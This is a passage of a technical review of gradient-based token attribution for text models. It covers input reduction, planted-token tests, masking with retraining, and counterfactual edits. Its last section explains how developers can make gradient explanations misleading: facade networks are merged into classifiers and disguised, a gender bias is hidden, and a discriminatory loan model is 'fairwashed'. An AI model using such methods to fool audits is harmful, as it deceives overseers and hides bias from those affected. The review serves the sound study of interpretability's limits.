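- It recomputes the attention weights with a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more even.
- It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do.
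- It halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input multiply, which turns the 360 in the query-key example into the correct 180.

In the self-repair example, suppose the weights are flattened from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to, say, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Because the third position now has nonzero weight, the gradient of the first attention score rises from zero to 0.4 · 0.2 · (1 − 0) = 0.08.

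An ablation by Edin and colleagues gives some idea of which change matters most for scoring tokens. They left out one change at a time and measured comprehensiveness, which is how far removing the top-ranked tokens lowers the prediction. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, leaving out the halving lowered comprehensiveness by 0.24 to 0.50 on all five models. Leaving out the normalisation change lowered it by 0.22 to 0.33 on four models and raised it slightly on the fifth. Leaving out the softmax change changed it by no more than 0.06, so although attention self-repair is common, correcting for it made little difference to which tokens ranked highest in this test.

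The halving is crude because it is exact only when both factors depend entirely on what is removed, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that one component may contribute much more to the query than to the key. They also assume that an edit to the input always disturbs all the attention scores that could compensate for one another. If an edit changes only one of them, the others will compensate, and the ordinary gradient, which is close to zero, is the better estimate.

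## How well do gradient scores predict what happens when tokens are removed?

In experiments on real models, gradient scores usually predict the effects of removing tokens better than random scores do, by a margin that depends on the model, the task and the gradient score used. The gradient norm has mostly predicted these effects better than gradient × input in BERT-family models, while gradient × input has often done better in older recurrent networks. In one general-purpose model tuned to follow instructions, neither was much better than chance. Most of these experiments date from before 2025 and used models far smaller than today's.

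### Deleting the least important words

One way to test a ranking of words by importance is to delete the lowest-ranked words first. If the ranking is right, these deletions should not change the prediction, and the remaining words should be the ones the model relied on. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tried this on three networks in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* and called it input reduction.

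They scored each word with gradient × input, using the probability of the predicted answer as the target score. Then they deleted the lowest-scoring word, rescored the shorter text, and repeated this until another deletion would have changed the answer. To get the text as short as possible, they also explored several deletion orders at once, choosing at each step among up to five of the lowest-scoring words.

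The three networks processed text with LSTMs, a recurrent design that predates transformers. One answered questions from SQuAD, where each answer is a span of an accompanying paragraph. Another classified sentence pairs from SNLI by whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the other (the hypothesis). The third answered questions about images from VQA. Feng and colleagues shortened the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact.

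The texts shrank to an average of 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the word "did" alone produced the same answer, and the network's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the full datasets, confidence dropped slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

Unlike the models, people did much worse on the reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers 200 examples per task, in either original or reduced form. On SQuAD, the workers' F1, a score out of 100 for the overlap between their answer and the correct one, fell from 80.58 to 31.72. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. When other workers compared a reduced SQuAD question with one that had lost the same number of words at random, they preferred the reduced one 53.70% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

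Feng and colleagues report that gradient × input selected the same words for deletion as an exhaustive search that measured the effect of every removal. So on these networks the gradient score worked as a stand-in for leave-one-out, and the approximation does not explain these odd leftovers.

### The word "Broncos"

One SQuAD paragraph describes where two American football teams stayed and trained. The Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The table shows the reduction of one question about this paragraph. The two confidence values are for the start and end of the answer, which remained "Stanford University" throughout.

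| Question | Confidence | Next word to go |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
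| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

A human reader would give "Broncos" the highest score, since it is the only word that settles which team the question is about. Gradient × input gave it the lowest, which correctly predicted that removing the word would have little effect. Without it, the network returned the same answer with almost the same confidence. Here the score reflected what the network used rather than what it should have used. The network may have matched "practice" in the question to "practiced at" in the sentence about Stanford. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model rather than the interpretation method, and leave-one-out would not have highlighted "Broncos" either.

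They found a more serious problem when they drew a new heatmap after each deletion. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. They made these heatmaps with leave-one-out, so the shift can't be an error of the gradient approximation. Deleting one supposedly unimportant word changed the measured effect of removing others.

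A small function shows how this can happen. Let

s = a·b + (1 − a)·c,

with a = b = c = 1, so that a works as a switch between b and c. Here gradient × input and the removal effect agree exactly:

| | Token a | Token b | Token c | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After deleting a | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Token a appears unimportant, and deleting it leaves the score at 1, but the deletion also shifts all the importance from b to c. Input reduction would delete a, then b, and end with c, which had an importance of zero in the original text.

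Removing one token can change the other tokens' scores because of the model's second derivatives. When token i's embedding eᵢ is set to zero, the gradient for another token j changes by approximately −Hⱼᵢeᵢ, where Hⱼᵢ is the matrix of mixed second derivatives for the two embeddings. This change can be large even if token i's own score, gᵢ · eᵢ, is zero. In a linear model, all the second derivatives are zero, so a heatmap would never shift. In any other model, a heatmap estimates the effect of deleting one token from the current text, and it is a mistake to read it as a set of weights that will still hold after several deletions.

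Training also explains part of the behaviour. The networks had seen only answerable questions in training, so they had not learned to be uncertain about unanswerable ones. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned them to spread their probability more evenly on reduced inputs. On SQuAD, the average reduced question then grew to 4.97 words, and human F1 on reduced questions rose to 51.61, with no loss of accuracy on normal ones. The Tesla question now reduced to "spend Astor money on?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened questions did not produce a similar improvement.

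Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because input reduction gave similar results on versions of the SQuAD network saved earlier in training. The words left after reduction also don't seem to be specific to one network. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI hypotheses to a network of a different design, it made the same prediction as the original network 81.3% of the time, which suggests both had learned the same statistical cues.

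### The same experiment on a transformer

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, ran a similar test on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They scored tokens by gradient × input on the loss and removed the lowest-scoring half at once. For tasks with two texts, they altered only one.

After the texts were shortened, RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same in 72.7% of cases on SNLI and 69.4% on MNLI, a similar dataset. Guessing among the three labels would give 33.3% on either. On two paraphrase datasets and one of film-review sentences, where chance is 50%, the prediction stayed the same in 76.7% to 82.5% of cases. Crowd workers judged about 86% of the shortened texts incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the originals.

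Replacing the same half of the tokens with random words changed more predictions than dropping them did, and on SNLI only 51.9% of predictions stayed the same. But word order mattered little, since sorting the tokens alphabetically preserved 79% to 88% of predictions. A fine-tuned RoBERTa evidently gets most of its answers from the presence of certain words, much as the LSTMs did.

The experiment is weaker as a test of the score because the score's sign may be reversed. Gupta and colleagues multiply each embedding by the gradient of the loss and treat high values as important. But by the first-order estimate, zeroing a token changes the loss by minus that product, so removing the tokens with the lowest signed scores should raise the loss most. If Gupta and colleagues applied the formula as printed, they deleted the strongest evidence for the label and kept the weakest. Even if they used the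 opposite sign, we would still want to know how many predictions stay the same when a random half of the tokens is removed.

### Planting the answer

In ordinary text nobody knows for certain which tokens a model used. Bastings and colleagues got round this by planting tokens that decide the label, as an earlier section mentioned in connection with the choice of norm. They invented new tokens, added them to the vocabulary, and inserted them into film reviews and Wikipedia comments according to one of three rules:

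- a single token determines the label;
- a token determines the label only if a certain other token is also present;
- two tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

They then trained classifiers on a mixture of real and altered texts. To confirm that each classifier had learned the rule, they tested it on texts that all contained the planted pattern, and accuracy was at least 99.7%. Models trained only on the original data should do no better than chance on the same texts, which rules out that the rest of the text reveals the label. They judged each importance score by its precision, the share of its top one or two tokens that were planted.

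They compared BERT with an LSTM. The table gives the precision of the L2 gradient norm and of gradient × input. IMDB consists of whole film reviews, which are about ten times as long as the sentences in SST-2. Toxicity consists of comments that may be abusive.

| Data and rule | BERT, norm | BERT, gradient × input | LSTM, norm | LSTM, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
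| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

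On BERT, the gradient norm does much better than gradient × input in every comparison. On the LSTM, gradient × input does better in seven comparisons, ties in one, and does worse only on long reviews with the context rule. The norm's precision of about 0.5 on the LSTM's two-token rules amounts to finding one planted token and missing the other. A reader would have had to go between 11 and 50 places down the ranking, on average, to find both.

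On BERT, gradient × input seems to have often given the decisive token a large score with the wrong sign. With a single planted token in SST-2, the method ranked that token first in 29% of cases, yet the token's average rank was 17. Its average rank in the remaining cases must therefore have been about 23, in sentences that average 20 tokens before BERT adds its own markers. This suggests that the method ranked the planted token either at the very top or at the very bottom.

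Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, which might explain the gradient norm's success. The failure of gradient × input seems better explained by the cancellation that normalisation causes, because the sign of the small remainder means little.

A further result supports this explanation. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients on BERT had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine rows of the table, whether they used 100 steps or 1,000. Suppose the model normalises its embeddings at once, so that multiplying all of them by a positive number t leaves the output as it was: s(tx) = s(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

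∇s(tx) = ∇s(x) / t.

Every token's gradient along the path from zero is then its final gradient multiplied by 1/t. This factor is the same for all tokens, so averaging over the path cannot change how the tokens rank, no matter how many steps are used.

On BERT, the norm also matched or beat LIME in every row but one, where it lost by 0.01. LIME used 3,000 randomly masked copies of each text, while the norm used a single gradient.

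However, the planted test may overstate how well the gradient norm identifies important tokens. The decisive tokens are new to the vocabulary, so their embeddings had less training than those of ordinary words. If these embeddings are also shorter, normalisation would give them larger gradients whether or not the model relied on the tokens. Planted rules are also cruder than the cues in ordinary language, so a score that finds them may miss subtler ones.

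### Masking and retraining

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) raise that last objection in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and use real datasets without planted tokens. They mask the tokens that a score ranks highest, retrain the model on the masked texts so that such texts are familiar to it, and measure how much its performance drops. If masking by the score lowers performance no more than masking at random, the score has not found important tokens.

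Ranking the tokens only once isn't enough to test a score fairly, because text can be redundant. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a score might correctly rank "great" first. But when "great" is masked, the retrained model uses "liked" instead, so performance hardly drops and the score wrongly appears inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues therefore mask a tenth of the tokens, retrain the model, recompute the scores on it, and mask another tenth, repeating this until all the tokens are masked. On a dataset of medical notes about diabetes, which contain many redundancies, the gradient tested as faithful only with this repeated procedure.

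The summary score compares areas under the performance curves:

faithfulness = (area between the random curve and the score's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance on fully masked text)

A score of 100% would mean that masking the first tenth of the tokens lowers the model's performance to its level with no words at all. A score of zero means the importance measure does no better than random.

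The paper's "Gradient" score is the length of the one-hot gradient, whose square is Σ_v (gᵢ · E_v)². Unlike the plain norm, it gives no weight to a steep direction in which no token's embedding has any component. It still doesn't single out the embedding of the token that is actually there, so it belongs with the norm rather than with gradient × input.

On RoBERTa, the length of the gradient scored 4.5 to 12.1 points higher than gradient × input on all eight datasets, though the confidence intervals overlapped on three. It scored 26.1% against 18.6% on SST, for instance, and 50.7% against 41.0% on SNLI. On an LSTM with attention, the results were mixed. Gradient × input scored far higher on film reviews, with 28.4% against 3.1% on IMDB, but on SNLI it scored −10.7%, worse than random masking, while the length of the gradient scored 18.7%. Planting and retraining are quite different designs,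 but their results agree for transformers and, at least on film reviews, for LSTMs.

Integrated gradients, which needed about 50 times as much computation here, did best on RoBERTa for three of the eight datasets and worse than the one-hot length on the other five. They scored −27.9% on the hardest of three bAbI datasets, which consist of artificial stories with questions.

The largest drops in performance tended to come within the first 10% or 20% of masked tokens, so the scores are better at picking a shortlist than at ordering the rest. For a text of 2,000 tokens, leave-one-out needs 2,000 extra forward passes. One backward pass can propose the 20 tokens most likely to matter, and a single forward pass with all 20 masked can check whether they matter as a group. This check catches false alarms, and redundant tokens if they are all on the list, but it can't reveal tokens that the gradient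 left off.

Retraining has its own drawbacks. It tests models of the same design trained on the same data, rather than the original model. Retraining can also leak the label. If a score marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the procedure masks "bad" in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones, and the retrained model can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. According to Madsen and colleagues, such leaks can make a score look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

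### Models that can read masked text

Madsen and colleagues (2024) avoid the retraining in their work on masked language models. Their fine-tuning already exposes the model to masked text, so they can run the same stepwise masking on a single model. This fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text, on average across 16 datasets. In a statistical test on the model's internal vectors, masked texts were consistently in line with the training distribution only after this kind of fine-tuning.

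The table gives the results for SST-2 and the second bAbI task. A signed score ranks tokens from the strongest support for a label to the strongest evidence against it, while an absolute score ranks them by the size of the score, ignoring its sign.

| Score | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the one-hot gradient (L2) | 40.4% | 96.3% |
| Gradient × input, absolute | 23.5% | 92.0% |
| Gradient × input, signed | −12.2% | 65.7% |
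| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3% | 98.3% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6% | 136.3% |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9% | 96.3% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3% | 136.0% |

Signed scores can exceed 100%, because masking only the evidence for a label can push the model towards the opposite label. The length of a gradient has no sign, so it can't distinguish "brilliant" from "dull" in a favourable review. The fair comparison is therefore with absolute leave-one-out. The two score equally on bAbI-2. On SST-2 the gradient scores 40.4% and leave-one-out 54.9%, but the gradient's result is respectable for a method that needs one backward pass.

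Using the sign of the score helps a great deal for integrated gradients and leave-one-out, but it hurts gradient × input, whose signed version does worse than random masking on SST-2. This agrees with the planted test, where the decisive token seemed to land at either end of the ranking. For gradient × input on such a model, ignoring the sign would work better, and using the norm would work better still.

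Integrated gradients did well here with a zero baseline, although that baseline had been useless on BERT. This may be because Madsen and colleagues shrink the vector that selects the word but leave the information about its position at full size. The balance between word and position then shifts along the path, and the normaliser can't undo that shift.

Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test because it ranks tokens by masking them, and the test also masks them. A search that looks directly for the most damaging order of masking reached 187.3% on SST-2, only a little above signed leave-one-out.

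### Are the altered texts still normal input?

Removing tokens may change a model's output partly because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because the words are missing. Retraining and masked training both address this problem. Where this problem occurs, a gradient score that disagrees with the removal effect may better indicate how the model handles normal text.

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how common such unfamiliar inputs are. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a decoder-only model with about two billion parameters. They had fine-tuned one for classification, and the other was the developer's version for following instructions. They counted a text as unfamiliar if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences.

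In one experiment, researchers altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in SST-2 sentences, choosing those with the largest L1 gradient norm. For the instruction-tuned model, a detector classified 19.9% of the texts as unfamiliar when the tokens were deleted, 94.8% when they were replaced with a mask token, and 80.9% when they were hidden from attention. For the fine-tuned model, the rates were below 1% for every method of removal. That could mean that fine-tuned models cope well with damaged text. But fine-tuning also makes a model less sensitive to the general properties of language, so the detector may have become less able to recognize unfamiliar text.

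The removal method also changed the conclusions. All the ways of altering text gave similar rankings of the importance scores on the fine-tuned model, but on the instruction-tuned model, deleting tokens, masking them and hiding them from attention gave rankings that had little in common.

### Replacing words with other words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh address this by replacing the removed tokens with real words. They trained separate language models, called editors, to fill gaps in a sentence so that it fits a given label. Their test masks the 10% of tokens that a score ranks highest, and an editor fills the gaps to fit the runner-up label. If the prediction doesn't flip, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. A score is better if fewer tokens have to be changed to flip the prediction. Only 1.4% of the sentences edited by the smallest editor were unfamiliar to the instruction-tuned model, compared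 with 8.3% for the largest.

The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked when using the smallest editor. Lower is better, and texts that never flipped count as 50%. All the scores are contrastive, measured against the runner-up label. AG-News is a set of news items in four categories.

| Score | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
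| Gradient norm, L1 | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Removal effect (zeroed embedding) | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm again beats gradient × input for both sets of film reviews, this time in a decoder-only design. It also beats the removal effect. The test probably favours the norm, though, because the editor can choose any new word and so works best where the output responds strongly to a change. That measures how sensitive the output is to a token, rather than how much the token contributed. Integrated gradients did no better than random, but the test used only five steps and a zero baseline, which is hardly a fair test of the method.

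For the instruction-tuned model, the scores beat random by only two to four points on film reviews. On AG-News with this editor, every score did slightly worse than random. Since people mostly use general-purpose models without fine-tuning them for one task, this result is more worrying than any from the tests on BERT. However, it comes from one small 2024 model and covers only classification.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

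Another difficulty affects tests that use the scores themselves and not just their order. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two existing measures that mask tokens at random, based on a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token. For "soft sufficiency", the evaluator keeps each token with probability sᵢ and otherwise zeroes its embedding, to see whether the supposedly important tokens are enough. For "soft comprehensiveness", the evaluator removes each token with probability sᵢ, to see how much is lost without those tokens.

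Both measures use a distance Δ between the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, and divide by Δ₀, the distance when every embedding is zero:

soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

soft comprehensiveness = Δ_remove / Δ₀

Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of these scores, 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. Both methods rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 2 tokens on average and the second only 1.32, so the first will tend to look more faithful on sufficiency merely because more of the text is left. It will also tend to look more faithful on comprehensiveness, because on that test it removes more of the text.

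Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, which they choose so that the average score equals a fixed target π. For a target of 0.5, the first method in the example needs α = 1 and the second α = 0.5. Both methods then have the same scores, so they get the same result. Repeating this for targets from 0 to 1 gives a curve for each method, and the area under the curve is the method's final score.

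The correction makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't answer the objection about unfamiliar inputs. In Huang and Chan's formula, the masking is "soft" only in that it is random. Every sample still contains tokens whose embeddings are entirely zero, which no real text produces.

They also run the test in two ways. In one, the model recomputes its attention weights from the masked text. In the other, it keeps the weights from the full text, so only the content of the missing tokens disappears. The second version removes the readjustment of attention that can hide a token's effect, but it measures something that never happens when a user deletes a word.

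Alongside the test they propose a new gradient score, Grad-ELLM. For each token i in a given layer, with attention weight λᵢ and value vector vᵢ, they compute

Hᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ · (w · vᵢ)),

where w is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the output of the attention block. This is gradient × input moved from the embeddings into the attention layers, where it measures what a token's content adds while the attention weights stay fixed. The ReLU discards tokens that count against the prediction. In place of the real attention weights, which tend to concentrate on a few tokens, Grad-ELLM uses a more even version. The final score combines several layers.

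Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, in both classification and free text generation. Grad-ELLM did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. Redundancy is one reason results on the two measures can differ. If either of two interchangeable words is enough to support the prediction, a method can score well on sufficiency by ranking just one of them highly, but it must rank both highly to score well on comprehensiveness.

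## Can a model show large gradients on tokens it does not use?

A model can have large gradients on tokens that barely affect its output, and the people who build it can choose which tokens those are. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* by adding a small second network to trained text classifiers. The predictions stayed nearly the same, but the largest gradient scores moved to the first word of the text or to words such as "the" and "of". They were concerned about a developer who lets outsiders audit a model but wants to hide what it relies on.

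### A small ripple with a steep slope

The method works because a function can be steep without ever going far, like the ripple 0.001·sin(10,000x) mentioned earlier. Suppose a model reads two tokens, each with an embedding of one number, and its score includes such a ripple:

s = 2a + 0.001·sin(10,000b).

Let a = 1 and b = 0.2π, which is about 0.628. At this value of b, the ripple is 0 and its slope is 10.

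| | Token a | Token b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2 | 10 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 6.28 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 evenly spaced points | 2 | 6.28 |
| Removal effect (embedding set to zero) | 2 | 0 |

Changing b can never change the score by more than 0.002, yet both simple gradient scores rank b well above a. Exact integrated gradients give the right answer because the ripple falls as much as it rises. The usual approximation, a sum over a limited number of points, can still be wrong. The ripple completes 1,000 cycles between 0 and b, so 50 evenly spaced points are exactly 20 cycles apart and all land where the slope is 10.

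SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added, so it is less affected by a ripple this fine. Noise of about 0.001 moves b by more than a whole cycle of the ripple, so the upward and downward slopes tend to cancel.

### Training the facade

Wang and colleagues call their second network a facade. It takes the same text as the original classifier and produces a score for every class, and the merged model adds the two sets of scores. If the facade gives every class the same score, the prediction doesn't change. But the merged model's gradients are also the sum of the two networks' gradients, so the facade's can dominate if they are large enough.

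They measured each token's share of the total gradient × input, ignoring signs:

aᵢ = |gᵢ · eᵢ| / Σⱼ |gⱼ · eⱼ|

The target score is the loss computed as if the model's own prediction were the correct label. (They label this score "Gradient", a name that other authors give to the norm.) They then trained the facade to minimise

−1000 · Σ aⱼ over the chosen tokens − H,

where H is the entropy of the facade's predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The first part rewards the facade for concentrating its gradient on the chosen tokens, and the second for having no opinion about the answer. Since aⱼ already contains a derivative, training requires second derivatives, but only those that involve the embeddings of the chosen tokens.

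The facade is trained directly on the gradient of the loss, so it changes that gradient, whereas adding the same amount to every logit would not.

As printed, the formula rewards the share of the gradient that falls on the chosen tokens, not the gradient's absolute size. A facade could therefore score very well in training while its gradients are still too small to outweigh the classifier's. In the paper's accompanying code, Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a version of the facade by hand, after looking at how its scores changed during training.

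### Merging it into the classifier

Running two networks side by side and adding their outputs would be easy to notice. Wang and colleagues therefore combined them layer by layer into what looks like one larger transformer:

- Each token's embedding in the merged model consists of the classifier's embedding followed by the facade's.
- Each weight matrix has the classifier's weights in one block, the facade's in another, and zeros everywhere else, so the networks do not influence each other.
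- Layer normalisation treats the two parts of each vector separately.
- The facade's attention heads sit beside the classifier's, since heads already work in parallel.
- Only the output layer adds the results.

The original classifiers were fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, which uses vectors of 768 numbers. The facades were transformers with vectors of 256, so a merged model has vectors of 1,024, the same as BERT-large. A developer could hide the blocks by shuffling the rows and columns of the matrices and replacing the zeros with small random numbers. This did not affect the result in preliminary experiments, but Wang and colleagues did not study how well it conceals the facade.

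Because the embeddings are kept separate, a token's merged gradient norm is √(p² + q²), where p is the length of the classifier's part of the gradient and q is the length of the facade's part. A word the classifier relies on might have p = 3 and q = 0, while the first word of the input has p = 1 and q = 4. Their merged norms are 3 and 4.1, so the first word now ranks higher, although the important word's gradient is as long as before. If merging leaves the probabilities unchanged, it can lengthen gradients but not shorten them.

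Wang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients before merging. They added the sum of |gᵢ · eᵢ| over all tokens to its training loss, and gave the ordinary loss three times as much weight as this term to preserve accuracy.

### Where the gradient went

The experiments covered sentiment in SST-2, sentence pairs in SNLI, questions in SQuAD, and biographies that the model had to classify as a surgeon's or a physician's. One kind of facade targeted the first token, and the other targeted stop words, which are common words that carry little meaning on their own.

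Accuracy hardly changed on most tasks. On SST-2 it was 92.7% before merging, 92.8% with the first-token facade and 92.2% with the stop-word facade. On SNLI it fell from 90.7% to 90.5% and 90.4%, respectively. The biography classifier dropped from 95.85% to 95.53% with either facade, a difference of one biography in a validation set of 313. On SQuAD, however, the stop-word facade lowered F1 from 85.2 to 83.3. Because accuracy can stay the same even when individual predictions change, Wang and colleagues also compared the predictions themselves and found that 99% were identical for sentiment and 98% for SNLI.

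The table gives the chosen tokens' average share of the total score, in percent, before and after merging.

| Task and chosen tokens | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, first token | 6.2 → 67.8 | 6.0 → 58.9 | 3.8 → 4.2 |
| SNLI, first token | 2.3 → 75.0 | 2.4 → 68.8 | 1.5 → 3.3 |
| SQuAD, first token | 1.0 → 11.4 | 1.0 → 17.1 | 2.6 → 2.6 |
| Biographies, first token | 2.7 → 56.7 | 2.7 → 38.8 | 1.6 → 2.6 |
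| SST-2, stop words | 24.2 → 78.1 | 23.2 → 72.7 | 21.4 → 21.8 |
| SNLI, stop words | 20.8 → 63.9 | 20.1 → 59.5 | 20.4 → 21.2 |
| SQuAD, stop words | 22.5 → 29.6 | 22.4 → 29.5 | 21.5 → 22.4 |
| Biographies, stop words | 15.7 → 62.0 | 14.7 → 59.5 | 14.4 → 18.2 |

On SST-2, the first token had the highest gradient × input score in 8.3% of sentences before merging and 99.5% afterwards. The facades were chosen for their high shares on the same validation data, which somewhat inflates the results, but selection could hardly explain differences this large.

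The facade had less effect on SQuAD than on SST-2. If the two networks' shares mix in proportion to the size of their scores, the facade's scores totaled about twice the classifier's on SST-2 but only about an eighth of the classifier's on SQuAD. Even so, the first word of the question became the top-ranked token in 49% of SQuAD cases.

The facade changed SmoothGrad's results nearly as much as it changed those of gradient × input. The facade's slope must therefore persist across the range of the added noise, unlike the very fine ripple in the two-token example.

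Integrated gradients scores barely changed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to implementation invariance, since two models that compute nearly the same function should get similar scores. But when they merged the facade with a classifier fine-tuned to have small gradients, the first token's share on SST-2 rose to 29.8%, and it ranked first in 47.8% of sentences. On SNLI its share reached only 5.3%. Merging LSTMs gave similar results to merging the ordinary BERT models. The first token's share on SST-2 was 62% for gradient × input and 18% for integrated gradients.

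This resistance is a little surprising, because Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients from a zero baseline did no better than gradient × input on BERT. The treatment of word position along the path may explain the difference, as with the results of Madsen and colleagues. A score can resist this manipulation and still be inaccurate.

### Effects on other gradient-based tests

Methods that use gradients to choose which words to change also gave misleading results. Wang and colleagues repeated Feng and colleagues' input reduction, which deletes the lowest-scoring words first. The stop-word facade raised the share of stop words among the remaining words from 21.7% to 61.5% on SST-2 and from 16.0% to 63.1% on SNLI. A reader who saw only the remaining words would wrongly conclude that the model relied on words such as articles and prepositions to classify film reviews in SST-2.

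The only test of the gradient norm was indirect and used HotFlip, a method that replaces words to change a model's prediction. The version used here always started with the token that had the largest gradient norm. On SST-2, one replacement changed the original classifier's prediction in 31.7% of cases. With the first-token facade, a similar share, 31.4%, needed two replacements, because HotFlip usually replaced the first word first and this had no effect. This directly confirms, on a small scale, that the token with the largest gradient could be swapped for another without changing the prediction.

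Someone might do this to hide a classifier's bias, as the experiment with biographies illustrates. Wang and colleagues removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that the classifier would learn to rely on gender. In the original model, the average gender pronoun had a gradient × input share of 1.7%, which was 15% above that of the average token. After they merged the model with the facade they had already trained for the sentiment task, the share fell to 0.6%, or 56% below average, even though the merged model contained the same biased classifier. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns well above average importance.

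### Predictions do not determine gradients

The merged models show that two models can make almost the same predictions and have very different gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version. The proof assumes that real data occupy only d of the input's D dimensions, with d much smaller than D. Then for any classifier, there is another that gives the same output on all the data but whose gradient nearly matches any chosen pattern. After suitable scaling, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the pattern is at most d/D. This is possible because agreement on the data fixes the gradient only in the directions along which the data vary, which leaves the other D − d directions free.

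Their example is a bank that decides on loans with the logit

0.9·gender + 0.1·income,

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds taxes as an input. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so 0.4·income − taxes is always zero, and the bank can add 1,000 times this expression without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. For a man with an income of 1, gradient × input gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. The bank still discriminates exactly as before, but its explanations now point to money.

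The removal effect is also misleading. Setting taxes to zero while leaving income at 1 raises the logit by 400, but no such applicant exists. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same scores as gradient × input, because the logit is linear. The old and new models agree at every point on the path, since scaling both income and taxes by the same factor preserves the 40% rate. Implementation invariance doesn't help here, because it applies only to models that agree on every possible input, including combinations that never occur.

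Two language models could give the same predictions on every possible text and still have different gradients, because a token's embedding can only be one of the vectors in the vocabulary. Suppose the embeddings are single whole numbers, and add the term sin(2πe) to a model's score, where e is the embedding of some token. The term is zero for every word in the vocabulary, so deleting, masking or replacing the token cannot reveal it, provided the mask token's embedding is also a whole number. Yet it adds 2π, about 6.28, to the gradient at every word. Predictions on text do not determine integrated gradients in general either, because that method uses gradients at points between zero and a real embedding, which are not text.

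### Does ordinary training produce such models?

Nothing in the facade experiments suggests that ordinary training gives a model large gradients on tokens it does not use. Before merging, the first token had between 1% and 6% of the gradient × input score, and only deliberate training changed that. Wang and colleagues also tried to train a single network directly to have misleading gradients, and in preliminary experiments this noticeably reduced its accuracy. Gradients can be misleading in principle, but it may be hard to make them so in a text classifier without adding a separate part. The gradient norm also reliably found planted tokens in BERT, which would be unlikely if ordinary training left gradients arbitrary.

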